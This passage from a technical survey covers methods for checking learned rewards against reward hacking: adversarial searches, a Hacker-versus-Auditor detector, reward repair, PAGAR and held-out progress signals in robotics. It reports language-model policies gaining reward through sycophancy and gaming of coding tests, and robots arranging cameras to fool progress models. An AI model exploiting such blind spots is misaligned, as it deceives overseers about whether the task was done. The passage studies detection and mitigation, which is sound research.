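An adversarial policy search pushes the judge's score down, so a flaw in the judge tends to produce false alarms, meaning good policies that the judge underrates. The remedy is to confirm each find with a measure that the search didn't use. Bukharin and colleagues put a second reward model inside the search and then asked four people and two language models whether the finds were really worse. They did this for three leading reward models:

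| Reward model under attack | Success rate, human judges | Success rate, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Success rate, Llama 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

For the 70B model, estimates of how often the attack works range from 24 to 83 percent, depending on the judge. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that language models can overrate the same answers as the reward model. Human judges rated only 50 answers per method, but that is enough to show that the 24 percent estimate is far too low.

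Errors that the reward and the judge share are more serious, because the search can't detect them. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses answers that every reward model overrates. Two IRL rewards fitted to the same demonstrations would have this problem. If both rewarded the sensor reading in Osei's cleaning room, both would score a floor covered in rugs as clean.

### Varying the search

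A single search can also fail because of where it starts. In Reddy and colleagues' navigation task, the agent trained from the lower left corner, near the goal, and the upper right contained a trap. Policies that maximised the learned reward from that corner almost never visited the trap, so the user never got to label it. When the agent later started from the upper right, it failed 75 percent of the time. The method that generated hypothetical behaviour anywhere on the map learned to recognise the whole trap, and its agent never entered it.

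The search should therefore start from every kind of state the agent might meet in use, and from several policies, including a random one, a copy of the expert and the co-trained policy, because an exploit close to one of these may be far from the others. It should also use different algorithms, since planning and trial-and-error learning can expose different errors. Random seeds and training budgets should vary for the same reasons as in a retraining test, though this can take a lot of compute. Bukharin and colleagues needed 672 GPU-hours for two rounds of searching and refitting, against 224 for ordinary training.

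### Adversarial Reward Auditing

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train a detector alongside the search. They too worked with preference-trained reward models. The method has two stages. In stage one they freeze a reward model and train two other models against each other. The Hacker is a language model that learns to maximise

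$$\hat R(x,y) + \lambda_A \log A(x,y) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref})$$

A is the output of the Auditor, a small classifier that estimates the probability that answer y to prompt x is genuinely good. The Hacker's objective increases with the reward and decreases when A is low or when its text drifts far from ordinary answers.

This objective doesn't penalise real quality, so a Hacker could do well by writing excellent answers. Beigi and colleagues handle this when they select bad examples for the Auditor, favouring Hacker answers that score above the answer people preferred and differ from the rejected answer in an unusual way. To measure how unusual the difference is, they compare the reward model's internal activations for the answers with the direction that separates the preferred answer from the rejected one. The Auditor takes these activations as input, not the text. A store of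 old exploits keeps it from forgetting earlier tricks as the Hacker finds new ones.

Stage two freezes the Auditor and trains an ordinary policy on the reward multiplied by A^γ, where A is the Auditor's rating of the answer. With γ = 2, an answer rated 0.89 keeps 79 percent of its reward, and one rated 0.21 keeps 4 percent.

Those two ratings are the averages from the main detection test, which used 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with high rewards:

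| Detector | Average score, genuine answers | Average score, exploits |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model itself | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Auditor | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The reward model's activations therefore contain information about exploitation that its final score loses. But averages can hide a lot of overlap. Beigi and colleagues also report an average AUC of 0.82, which is the probability that the Auditor rates a random genuine answer above a random exploit. Elsewhere they give error rates of 4 to 9 percent, which would imply an AUC above 0.9. The two results can't describe the same set of answers, and the lower AUC is safer to plan by.

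They trained on three kinds of exploit: sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), padding answers, and gaming the tests in coding tasks. A Hacker that trained only on coding raised the rate of sycophancy from 36.2 to 58.7 percent. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of gaming in coding tasks from 4.2 to 28.3 percent. Finding an exploit in one domain is therefore a reason to look for exploits in others.

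Detection transferred less evenly. An Auditor trained on sycophancy or length could detect the other with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77, but transfer to or from coding gave only 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. Beigi and colleagues add that their method may miss flaws in the preference data and exploits that follow the usual direction of people's preferences. The method also needs access to the reward model's internal activations, which a neural discriminator from IRL has but a weighted sum of a few features does not.

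No published study appears to have run an adversarial policy search on a reward from a standard IRL method. Fu and colleagues ran retraining tests instead. The closest work is *IR³*, which interprets the rewards it recovers to look for reward hacking. Its experiments would suit an adversarial search well, because they start from five known reward models that could be used to judge the policies the search finds. For now, the evidence about how easily such a search can exploit an IRL reward comes from related methods.

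### Correcting the reward

Once a search finds an exploit and a second measure confirms it, the simplest response is to add it to the bad examples and fit the reward again. Bukharin and colleagues pair each exploit with an above-average ordinary answer, which they mark as preferred, and add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data. They then train a new reward model from scratch and attack it again. Policies trained on the resulting rewards kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before. Adding many more exploits made the policy worse, probably because the exploits were too alike.

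This approach suits IRL because IRL already compares the expert's behaviour with worse behaviour. GRACE similarly adds its learner's behaviour to the bad examples. The confirmation step matters here because a discriminator trained to reject every policy the search returns will also learn to reject the good ones.

Beigi and colleagues compared refitting with their own method on one language model:

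| Training method | Sycophancy rate | Gaming rate in coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary training on the reward | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Reward refitted on exploits from Bukharin and colleagues' search | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Reward refitted on the Hacker's exploits | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Reward multiplied by the Auditor's rating | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Refitting removed somewhat more than half of the increase in sycophancy but less than half of the increase in gaming. Beigi and colleagues argue that a refitted reward is a one-off repair that a policy can eventually get around. Their own method still left gaming at nearly five times its starting rate.

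Another response is to keep the reward and learn a correction to it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* adds a learned term g to a human-written proxy reward. The method repeatedly trains a policy on the current reward, collects preferences between that policy's episodes and those of a reference policy, and fits g to the preferences.

Preferences alone don't determine which episode's reward to correct. Suppose the proxy gives 10 to delivery and 12 to rugs, and someone prefers the delivery. Raising delivery to 14 or lowering rugs to 8 would explain the choice equally well. The method penalises changes to the preferred episode, so it lowers rugs. It also penalises changes to any pair that the proxy already ranked correctly. Without these two penalties, the correction gave too much credit to poor actions by the reference policy, and results were worse and less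 stable.

The tests covered four simulated tasks: pandemic rules, insulin dosing, motorway traffic and a small tomato-watering game. With simulated preferences, policies trained on the repaired rewards beat the reference policy in all four tasks and by the end matched or beat every alternative method. The paper also proves that if the trained policy stops changing from one round to the next, it does at least as well as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free preferences of a particular kind, and matching the reference policy may not mean performing well.

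A retraining test then trained new policies on the repaired rewards with different seeds. These policies did reliably well, and longer training was harmless in the traffic and pandemic tasks. In the insulin task, training for longer than during the repair eventually made the true return fall, which a test limited to the original training length would have missed. The method could also start from an IRL reward, but the experiments don't cover that case.

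### When the search finds nothing

After two rounds of refitting, Bukharin and colleagues' search stopped succeeding. How reassuring that is depends on the number of attempts and on the search. Suppose each independent run has a probability p of finding an exploit. The chance that n runs all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper limit on p with 95 percent confidence:

$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

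| Runs, all without an exploit | Upper limit on the discovery rate per run |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Fifty runs without an exploit therefore limit the rate to about 6 percent, because at any higher rate, 50 runs would find at least one exploit more than 95 percent of the time. This limit is not the probability that the reward is exploitable, and it doesn't measure how bad an undiscovered exploit would be. A rate below the limit can still matter. If ordinary training found an exploit 5 percent of the time, a developer who trained 20 policies on the reward would have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one that exploits it.

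The limit applies only to the search that produced it, and a comparison by Bukharin and colleagues shows how misleading it could be to forget this. One of their baselines, StyleAdv, rewrites an answer in a different style. It made 50 attempts on each of 128 prompts and never succeeded, so by the formula its success rate per prompt is probably below 2.3 percent. That limit is fair for StyleAdv, but a search that trained a policy to find disagreement succeeded on every held-out prompt against the same reward model.

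As with retraining, the strength of the evidence about the IRL method depends on how many rewards a researcher learns, not on how many searches they run on each one. Even if ten searches always exposed a bad reward, finding no exploits in five learned rewards would show only, with 95 percent confidence, that at most about 45 percent of the method's rewards are bad.

A researcher can check the strength of a search by planting a known exploit, for example by adding a bonus for covered cells to a copy of the reward. If the search finds the planted exploit in 45 of 50 runs, then failing to find an exploit in the original reward is some evidence that it has none that are similarly hard to find. If the search finds the planted exploit in only 2 runs, the same failure is little evidence.

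### Searching over rewards

The searches above fix the reward and look for a bad policy. One can also search all the rewards that fit the demonstrations for a reward under which a given policy does badly, and train the policy to do better under it. The aim is to find a policy that does well whichever of these rewards is the true one, rather than to judge a single reward.

Ordinary IRL, as *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it, already asks a policy to match the expert under any reward. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance*, ask for something different. They keep every reward under which the expert comes within ε of the best possible return, and choose the policy whose worst return over that set is highest. Their example has two routes and two possible rewards, and the expert takes the top route:

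| Route | Return under reward 1 | Return under reward 2 | Worst return | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 100 | 70 | 70 | 20 |
| Bottom | 90 | 90 | 90 | 10 |

If ε is 25, both rewards are consistent with the expert's behavior, because the expert scores at most 20 less than the best route under either one. A method that must match the expert under both rewards takes the top route, because the bottom route scores 10 less than the expert under reward 1. Huang and colleagues' method takes the bottom route, which guarantees a score of 90.

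This **max-min** rule can fail when the set contains uninformative rewards. If the all-zero reward were a candidate, as it can be for any demonstration, both routes would have a worst return of zero and the rule couldn't choose between them. Minimizing worst-case regret avoids this problem, because every policy has zero regret under a reward that treats all policies alike. In the example, taking the top route a third of the time minimizes worst-case regret, limiting it to 6.7 under either reward.

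Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, apply the max-min rule to the rewards that have a given correlation r with a proxy, measured on the behaviour of a reference policy. They solve for the worst such reward exactly, which leads to this guarantee:

$$\frac{J(\pi,R) - J(\pi_{ref},R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

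Here g is how much higher the policy scores than the reference under the proxy, in standard deviations, and χ² again measures the difference in visit counts. Training maximises the right-hand side.

In the earlier example with rugs at 12, r is 0.91. For a robot that always delivers quickly, the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.20 for the bound from *Correlated Proxies*. The actual gain is 0.33. For a robot that always uses rugs, the formula gives a loss of 7.6, which equals the true loss because, with only three options, the worst reward in the set is the true one.

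Liu and colleagues tested the method in language-model training and in the same four kinds of simulated task as the reward-repair work. Their policies had better worst-case returns than policies from the method in *Correlated Proxies* and stayed competitive under the true reward. A variant that considers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features also shows which features lower the policy's return under the worst-case reward. This variant's advantage shrank when the true reward depended on features outside the known set.

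None of these proxies came from IRL, and two difficulties would be greater with rewards that did. First, if the reference policy never visits a state, the correlation doesn't limit the reward there, so the worst case is unboundedly bad. In practice a classifier estimates the difference in visit counts, and an undertrained one can fail to detect that the policy enters such states. Second, Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose r, and a competent expert's narrow behaviour would give little evidence for estimating it.

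### PAGAR

Zhou and Li developed PAGAR (Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward), a regret-based method for IRL. They define a task by a set of acceptable policies and call a reward **task-aligned** if every acceptable policy earns a higher return under it than every unacceptable one.

*PAGAR* (Zhou and Li, 2023), an earlier version of the work, defined alignment more loosely, requiring only that policies with high enough returns succeed and those with low enough returns fail. The difference matters for the proxy that gave quick delivery 8, slow delivery 7 and rugs 7.5. If both kinds of delivery are acceptable and these are the only policies, the proxy is aligned by the 2023 definition because its best policy does the task, but misaligned by the later one because rugs outscore slow delivery.

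PAGAR first collects the candidate rewards that explain the expert well enough. Each reward has an IRL score, roughly the expert's return minus that of the best policy, and a reward is a candidate if its score is at least δ. The method then solves

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{r \in R_{E,\delta}} \left[\max_{\pi'} J(\pi',r) - J(\pi,r)\right]$$

where R_{E,δ} is the set of candidates. The policy π is the protagonist. A second policy, the antagonist, trains only to do as well as possible under the current reward, so that its return can stand in for the best one. Each round improves both policies and then changes the reward to widen the gap between them, with a penalty if the reward stops explaining the expert.

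Zhou and Li prove that the result is an acceptable policy under two main conditions, which are roughly as follows. First, a policy can fall somewhat short of the best return under the task-aligned candidates and still do the task. Second, some policy close to the demonstrations falls only slightly short under every candidate, aligned or not. They expect these conditions to hold more often for tasks with a clear success or failure, such as reaching a target. Nobody can check the conditions directly, because that would require knowing which candidates are aligned.

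In one set of experiments, the agent had to navigate small grid worlds where it saw only the area in front of it and the objects moved every episode. With ten demonstrations, adding PAGAR to GAIL and to a variant of GAIL produced good policies in fewer trial runs, and the advantage over the variant was larger with a single demonstration. The PAGAR versions also did better when the agent trained in a different layout from the expert's. On simulated robots, PAGAR mostly made learning faster. These experiments tested the trained policy, and PAGAR doesn't produce a single reward that someone could safely freeze and reuse, because the reward it uses to train the policy changes as the policy does.

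Whether PAGAR works can depend on δ. In a small example from the 2023 paper, the agent must reach each of two states at least half the time. Maximum entropy IRL put all the reward on one state, and the best policy for that reward reached the other less than a quarter of the time. That reward had the highest possible IRL score, about 2.8. PAGAR succeeded once δ was below 1.1, because the set then included enough rewards for reaching the other state.

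Lowering δ can also do harm. In the earlier table, the true weights are 0.8 for deliveries and −0.2 for covered cells, and a rival reward gives 0.5 to each. The expert trails the covering robot by 0.55 under the rival, so a δ of −0.5 excludes the rival and a δ of −0.6 includes it. If the rival is a candidate and the only choices are to act like the expert or to cover the dirt, the policy with the smallest worst-case regret covers the dirt in 23 percent of episodes. This is worse than copying the expert, though better than optimising the rival alone, which would cover the dirt in every episode. Zhou and Li suggest starting with a small set of candidates and adjusting it according to how well the learned policy does, which requires a measure of success that doesn't come from the candidates.

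## Measuring progress with a held-out signal

Retraining tests, adversarial searches and the choice of δ in PAGAR all need a measure of success that doesn't come from the recovered reward. A **held-out progress signal** measures how much of the task the agent has done, and it isn't used to learn the reward, train the policy or choose which version of the policy to keep. If the recovered return keeps rising during training while this signal falls, the policy is gaining return at the expense of the task.

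"Held-out signal" is not a standard term. In imitation learning, the related problem of choosing the best checkpoint (a copy of the policy saved during training) without access to the true reward is called "blind model selection". *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (2024) addresses this problem by dividing the agent's score under the learned reward by the expert's. That ratio may help to pick a checkpoint, but it can't serve as a held-out signal, because both scores come from the learned reward.

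The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, comes closer in *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, which calls for metrics and probes of a model's internals that reveal when a reward model's judgments "disagree with hold-out evaluations". It lists this as an established problem and focuses on reward models for language models, but the same question applies to a reward learned by IRL.

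### What keeps a signal held out

The signal is held out only if nobody uses it to fit or select the reward, or to train the policy, even as a small bonus. Although the IRL algorithm sees only demonstrations, an engineer who tries ten IRL settings and keeps the reward whose retrained policy succeeds most often has used the success rate to select the reward.

Choosing a checkpoint by the held-out signal also biases the signal, though less obviously. Suppose five checkpoints each have a true success rate of 50 percent, and the engineer runs each of them 20 times. On average, the best of the five will succeed in about 63 percent of its trials, so reporting that figure overstates the policy's success rate by about 13 points. *WireCraft* (2026), a simulated benchmark for plugging in cables, chose its checkpoints by success on the evaluation runs themselves, and warns that its figures are therefore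 "an optimistic, best-observed estimate". Running the chosen checkpoint again on fresh trials removes this bias.

Using the true reward to decide when to stop training can also affect published comparisons. *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching* (2022) scored several methods with and without this stopping rule. Without it, the results of the two adversarial methods varied a great deal. A method can therefore look dependable only because the researchers had access to the true reward, which a user won't have.

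Finally, like the judge in an adversarial search, the signal must not share the reward's blind spots. *Tev* (2026), a system that generates long computer tasks for AI agents, scores the agent's work with two programs. One gives partial credit as the agent completes checkable steps, and the other judges the finished work. They share no code, so a bug in one doesn't carry over to the other, but both could still be based on the same misunderstanding of the task. This condition is a matter of degree, and it is the hardest to verify.

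### What can serve as the signal

In simulation, the obvious choice is the **game score or simulator return**. It takes almost no effort to compute and has no measurement error, but it is written by hand and can be a bad measure of the task. If the CoastRunners score had been used to check a policy learned from human players, it would have ranked the boat circling in the lagoon above the people who finished the race.

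**Task success**, a yes or no at the end of each episode, is much harder to get wrong. But it takes many more trials on a real robot, since each trial yields only one bit of information. According to *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for robot policies, the 95 percent interval around a success rate near one half is about 30 percentage points either way with 10 trials and 10 with 100. Task success also doesn't measure how the agent succeeded, so it misses problems like the roundabout routes of the Arctic ship policies.

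**Human ratings** of sampled episodes can capture details that a yes-or-no result misses. In RoboArena, an evaluation run across several laboratories, a person watches policies attempt the same task without knowing which is which, scores each attempt from 0 to 100, and explains which was better. This takes a lot of labor, because someone has to run the robot, reset the scene and watch. Ratings can also miss the same errors as the reward. As AISI notes, a reward model trained on flawed human judgments can give high scores to work that is subtly wrong. If the same people then rate the policy's work, they will probably approve it too.

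A **separately trained progress model** estimates from video how much of the task the robot has completed. It is the most convenient candidate because it can easily score every frame of every episode, but the robotics evidence below suggests it is also the least trustworthy.

An even easier measure to obtain is how accurately the policy predicts the expert's actions in demonstrations it hasn't trained on. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) tested this with four kinds of policy on a low-cost robot arm. Lower prediction error was associated with higher success, but mainly because both improved with more demonstrations. Among checkpoints trained on the same demonstrations, the correlation vanished. Prediction error therefore can't replace trials for choosing the best checkpoint from a training run.

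### Reading the two curves together

Suppose an engineer freezes a recovered reward, trains a policy on it, and saves five checkpoints. Each checkpoint then attempts the task 100 times. The figures are invented. The last column uses the Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) writes out for success rates:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

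Here p̂ is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence.

| Checkpoint | Recovered return | Success in 100 trials | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20% | 13–29% |
| 2 | 20 | 45% | 36–55% |
| 3 | 30 | 60% | 50–69% |
| 4 | 40 | 52% | 42–62% |
| 5 | 50 | 30% | 22–40% |

The recovered return rises throughout, while success rises and then falls. To see whether a fall could be chance, take the gap between two success rates and divide it by the gap's standard error, assuming that both checkpoints really have the same success rate p̄:

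$$z = \frac{\hat p_1 - \hat p_2}{\sqrt{2\,\bar p(1-\bar p)/n}}$$

From checkpoint 3 to checkpoint 4, p̄ is 0.56, the standard error is 0.070 and z is 0.08/0.070 = 1.14. Two equally good policies would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. From checkpoint 3 to checkpoint 5, p̄ is 0.45 and z is 0.30/0.070 = 4.3. A difference this large would happen by chance about once in 50,000 comparisons. The engineer picked checkpoint 3 for comparison because it was the highest, which exaggerates the fall a little. But five checkpoints allow only ten pairs, and multiplying the probability by ten still leaves it at about one in 5,000.

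So the engineer can't tell whether the policy had started to exploit the reward by checkpoint 4, but by checkpoint 5 it was clearly doing the task worse. With only 10 trials per checkpoint, even this large fall would have been unclear, because 6 successes and 3 successes would give overlapping intervals of 31 to 83 percent and 11 to 60 percent.

Detecting a small difference in success rate takes many trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, estimates that distinguishing a 60 percent success rate from a 70 percent one takes about 356 trials per policy, for a test that detects a real difference of that size 80 percent of the time. By the same calculation, distinguishing 60 percent from 52 percent takes about 600 trials per policy.

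Testing both checkpoints on the same room layouts can reduce this number, because only the layouts that one solves and the other fails help compare them. Suppose checkpoint 4 fails on 9 layouts that checkpoint 3 solved, and solves 1 that checkpoint 3 failed. The success rates are still 60 and 52 percent, but a split this uneven would occur by chance only 2 percent of the time. If the checkpoints instead disagreed on 40 layouts, split 24 to 16, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 27 percent of the time. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, calculates that detecting a 20-point difference takes 57 matched pairs. The review also quotes a warning that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise.

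Results also vary between training runs, and more trials don't fix that. *Effective Tuning Strategies for Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2024) trained the same model ten times on 20 demonstrations. The average success rate was 31.2 percent, but it was 18.8 percent using the worst result for each task and 49.2 percent using the best. Success did fall at checkpoint 5, but it might not fall in another run with the same reward. As in a retraining test, the rising recovered return suggests that the reward caused the fall, not unstable training. To be sure, the engineer should repeat the training with several seeds and see whether success falls again.

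### Progress models in robotics

Robotics researchers now often learn progress models from demonstrations and use them as rewards. They usually label each frame by its position in time, so frame 30 of a successful 100-frame demonstration gets a progress value of 0.3. This assumes that the expert is always getting closer to the goal. Progress models are closely related to IRL, since both infer a reward from competent behaviour.

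Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, surveyed how researchers validate progress reward models. Some evaluations compare predicted progress with human scores or known stages of the task. Others test whether the predictions remain reliable with new cameras, robots or tasks, and others test whether they help to train or select policies. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating one kind of result as evidence of another. A better policy doesn't show that the progress estimate was faithful, because the result also depends on the training algorithm, the resets and the environment. A benchmark of smooth, successful demonstrations can't distinguish progress from elapsed time.

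One common test checks whether predicted progress is higher for later frames than for earlier ones in expert videos. A signal that only tracked elapsed time would get a perfect score. To detect this flaw, a test has to include failures, pauses, reversals and videos paired with the wrong instruction.

In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) ran a harder test with real robot videos and human ratings from RoboArena. They measured how often three reward models ranked two attempts in the same order as a person. One model was trained on successful demonstrations and altered copies of them, one was GPT-5 with a prompt, and one was a vision-language model fine-tuned to predict progress. For picking up and placing objects, all three agreed with people on 72 to 77 percent of pairs. For tool use, agreement fell to between 52 and 62 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

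In one video from the researchers' own robot, the instruction was to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The robot hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high rewards. The models were trained with different methods, but Tian and colleagues trace their errors to the same cause, that robot datasets contain very few recorded failures. Separately trained models can therefore share errors, so one may not be a reliable check on another.

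Showing GPT-5 videos of real failures, with scores for each moment, raised its agreement with people by about 10 percent even on the hardest tasks. Written descriptions of the same failures made little difference. *SARM2* (2026) found a related weakness when it compared two progress models on policies in training. The older model, although fine-tuned on labelled attempts, often showed rising progress while the robot was visibly struggling.

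### Correcting the progress model during training

A policy in training visits many states that no expert video contains. Tan, Adineera and Kim (2026), in *ProgAgent*, deal with this by teaching the model to expect little progress there. Their model looks at the first frame, the current frame and a goal frame, and predicts progress as a bell curve with a mean and a spread. It trains on two kinds of data at once:

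$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[D_{KL}(N(\delta,\sigma^2)\,\|\,E_\phi)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\big[D_{KL}(E_\phi\,\|\,N(0,\sigma_0^2))\big]$$

E_φ is the model's prediction and δ is the true fraction of the way through the expert video. The left-hand term fits the model to the expert videos. The right-hand term, called push-back, pulls predictions for the policy's own frames towards zero, with a wide spread. *PROGRESSOR* (2024) used a similar correction earlier.

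ProgAgent's policy learned three simulated tasks in sequence, pressing a button in 98.8 percent of attempts, opening a door in 73.5 percent and closing a window in 72.6 percent. A GAIL agent succeeded in 48.9, 60.3 and 65.2 percent. ProgAgent also has methods for remembering earlier tasks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The strongest competing method scored nearly as well, at 98.5, 71.3 and 68.4 percent. Removing push-back substantially lowered success on the last task, which is better evidence that it helps.

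Push-back lowers the score of everything the policy does, including the good parts, a problem similar to the one GAIL has with a perfect learner. Suppose both bell curves have the same fixed spread, β is 0.25, and the expert and policy visit a state equally often. If that state's label in the expert videos is 0.8, the prediction settles at 0.8/1.25 = 0.64. The more the policy resembles the expert, the more good states get scores that are too low.

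The reward that Tan and colleagues build from the predictions is the change in progress at each step, γΦ(o_t) − Φ(o_{t−1}), where Φ is the predicted mean. They say that this form preserves the best policy, since it is potential shaping. But shaping protects a reward to which someone adds it, and here there is no other reward. Over T steps with a fixed model, the rewards add up to

$$\gamma^T \Phi(o_T) - \Phi(o_0)$$

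so the policy's total depends only on the predicted progress at the end. If the model overrates some final state, the policy gains by reaching it. And because the model keeps changing in response to the policy, nobody could use it as a held-out signal for that policy.

### Watching progress without rewarding it

In *Reward-DAgger*, Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) point out that a policy trained directly on an imperfect learned reward may exploit its errors. They avoid much of this risk by using a frozen progress model only to detect when the robot needs help. An expert then takes over, and the policy later trains on the expert's corrections.

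The trigger detects two patterns in the predicted progress, which runs from 0 to 1. One is a sudden drop, such as when the robot lets go of an object. A drop counts if, over the last 75 steps, the rank correlation between progress and time is below −0.9 and progress has fallen by at least 0.05. The other is a stall, where progress shows no upward trend over the last 225 steps.

In simulation, the best settings reached a balanced accuracy of at least 0.96 on each of four tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the failed attempts that set off the trigger and the successful attempts that didn't. Li and colleagues then took one group of settings, chosen on simulated tasks, and used it unchanged on a real robot. Each success rate below comes from 20 attempts, after two rounds of corrections:

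| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Move bread to a bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Empty a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

The other two methods ask for help based on estimates of the policy's own uncertainty or risk. Reward-DAgger improved on every task, but with only 20 attempts per task. Its total successes rose from 39 to 51 out of 80, a gain that chance would produce about 6 percent of the time. The simulated results are more reliable because they use 100 attempts per checkpoint and three seeds, and they show gains on all four tasks.

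An error in the progress model does less harm here than it would if the model supplied the reward. If the model wrongly detects a stall, the expert takes over unnecessarily. If it misses a failure, the policy loses a useful correction but isn't rewarded for the failure. The signal isn't perfectly held out, since it determines which mistakes the expert corrects, and failures that look like progress will tend to persist. *FIERCE* (2026), a method for training small, fast robot policies with progress and failure scores, adds that whether such a score stays accurate after the policy changes is a separate empirical question. Li and colleagues' trigger also fires only after a stall has lasted several seconds, so it is a poor safeguard against failures that do damage immediately.

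### What happens when a policy trains on the signal

Suppose a progress model recognises every success but mistakes 5 percent of failures for success, in cases where the gripper hides the object from the camera. If a policy trained on a different signal succeeds in 60 of 100 attempts, the model counts 2 of the 40 failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 62 percent. This is close enough to the true rate for the model to be a good held-out signal.

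Suppose the policy is now trained on the progress model. Failures that hide the object get the same reward as successes, and hiding the object may be easier than picking it up. If the policy learns to end 90 percent of its failures that way, the success rate measured with the model will be 96 percent while the true rate is still 60 percent. The model hasn't changed. Its errors used to be rare because training didn't reward the policy for causing them, and now it does.

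Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) measured this effect directly in *SOLE-R1*. They trained robots from random behaviour on 40 tasks, with a model's predicted progress as the only reward, and then compared it with the true reward. With GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro as the reward models, both since superseded, most failures combined high predicted progress with low true reward. The robots had learned to arrange the camera or the objects so that the models confidently predicted success. With SOLE-R1, which Schroeder and colleagues trained specifically to judge progress, predicted progress was usually low when the robots failed, which is a safer kind of failure. Policies trained with SOLE-R1 succeeded at least half the time on 24 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini.

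A further experiment with SOLE-R1 is directly relevant to learning from demonstrations. Policies exploited the model much more when it was trained on near-expert videos and reversed copies of them, without real failed attempts. It gave inflated scores to states that merely looked close to the goal, such as a gripper hovering near a handle.

A small sample of true outcomes can reveal this drift. In the example above, an engineer who checks 100 episodes by hand early in training and 100 later would find that the share of failures the model scores wrongly rose from 5 to 90 percent. Fresh trials scored only by the progress model wouldn't help, because they correct for luck in choosing a checkpoint but not for the model's errors.

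### Why not train on the good signal?

If an engineer has a trustworthy measure of success that is easy to check, and an untrained policy sometimes succeeds, it makes sense to train on that measure directly. There may then be little reason to recover a reward with inverse reinforcement learning.

But the good signal is often too slow or expensive to train on. The five-point curve above took 500 trials. If each takes two minutes to run, score and reset, that is about 17 hours of robot time. At the same pace, a training run of 10,000 episodes would take two weeks without a break, and human ratings would cost more.

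Success is also too sparse to train on in many tasks, even when it is good enough for judging a policy. A policy that never succeeds gets the same reward whatever it does, so it can't learn from that reward. In an example from Schroeder and colleagues, a pretrained robot policy was given an ambiguous instruction in a cluttered scene. Steering the policy by success alone failed entirely, while steering it by predicted progress raised its success rate from 2 percent to a median of 12 percent, which is still low.

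*Event2Reward* (2026) trains a robot on the environment's own success reward and adds the change in predicted progress as potential-based shaping. Because the robot still trains on a real reward, errors in a frozen progress model can slow learning but shouldn't change which policy is best, provided the end of the episode is handled properly. The same method would work with a reward from IRL as the shaping term.

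But success is then part of the training signal, and a policy may exploit flaws in the success check, such as a sensor that registers a drawer as closed when something is pressing on it. The engineer needs another measure to catch that, perhaps ratings of 100 sampled episodes. It is therefore worth leaving one good measure out of training, even when using it would speed up learning. If every available measure is in the reward, a high score on any of them could mean either that the robot does the task or that it has only learned to score well on that measure.

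## Reward uncertainty and interpretation as checks

An engineer without an independent measure of success can still check a recovered reward function in two ways. They can keep many reward functions that fit the demonstrations and test how a policy performs under the unfavourable ones, or analyse one to see what it rewards.

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Most IRL methods return a single reward even when many would fit. Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, returns a probability distribution over rewards. It starts with a prior P(R), which describes how plausible each reward is before anyone has seen the demonstrations D, and updates it:

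$$P(R \mid D) \;\propto\; P(R) \prod_{(s,a)\in D} \frac{e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,b)}}$$

The product is the likelihood, the probability that a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with reward R would have taken the recorded actions. The result, P(R | D), is the posterior.

Suppose one candidate reward gives quick delivery, slow delivery and rugs their true returns of 10, 6 and 0, and a second gives them 10, 6 and 12. With β = 0.5, the probability that the demonstrator chooses quick delivery is 88 percent under the first reward and 26 percent under the second. If the two rewards start out equally probable and the demonstrator delivers quickly five times in a row, the probability of the second falls to about 0.2 percent. But if two rewards differ only in ways that don't affect the demonstrator's choices, the likelihood is the same for both, so the posterior is as uncertain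 between them as the prior was.

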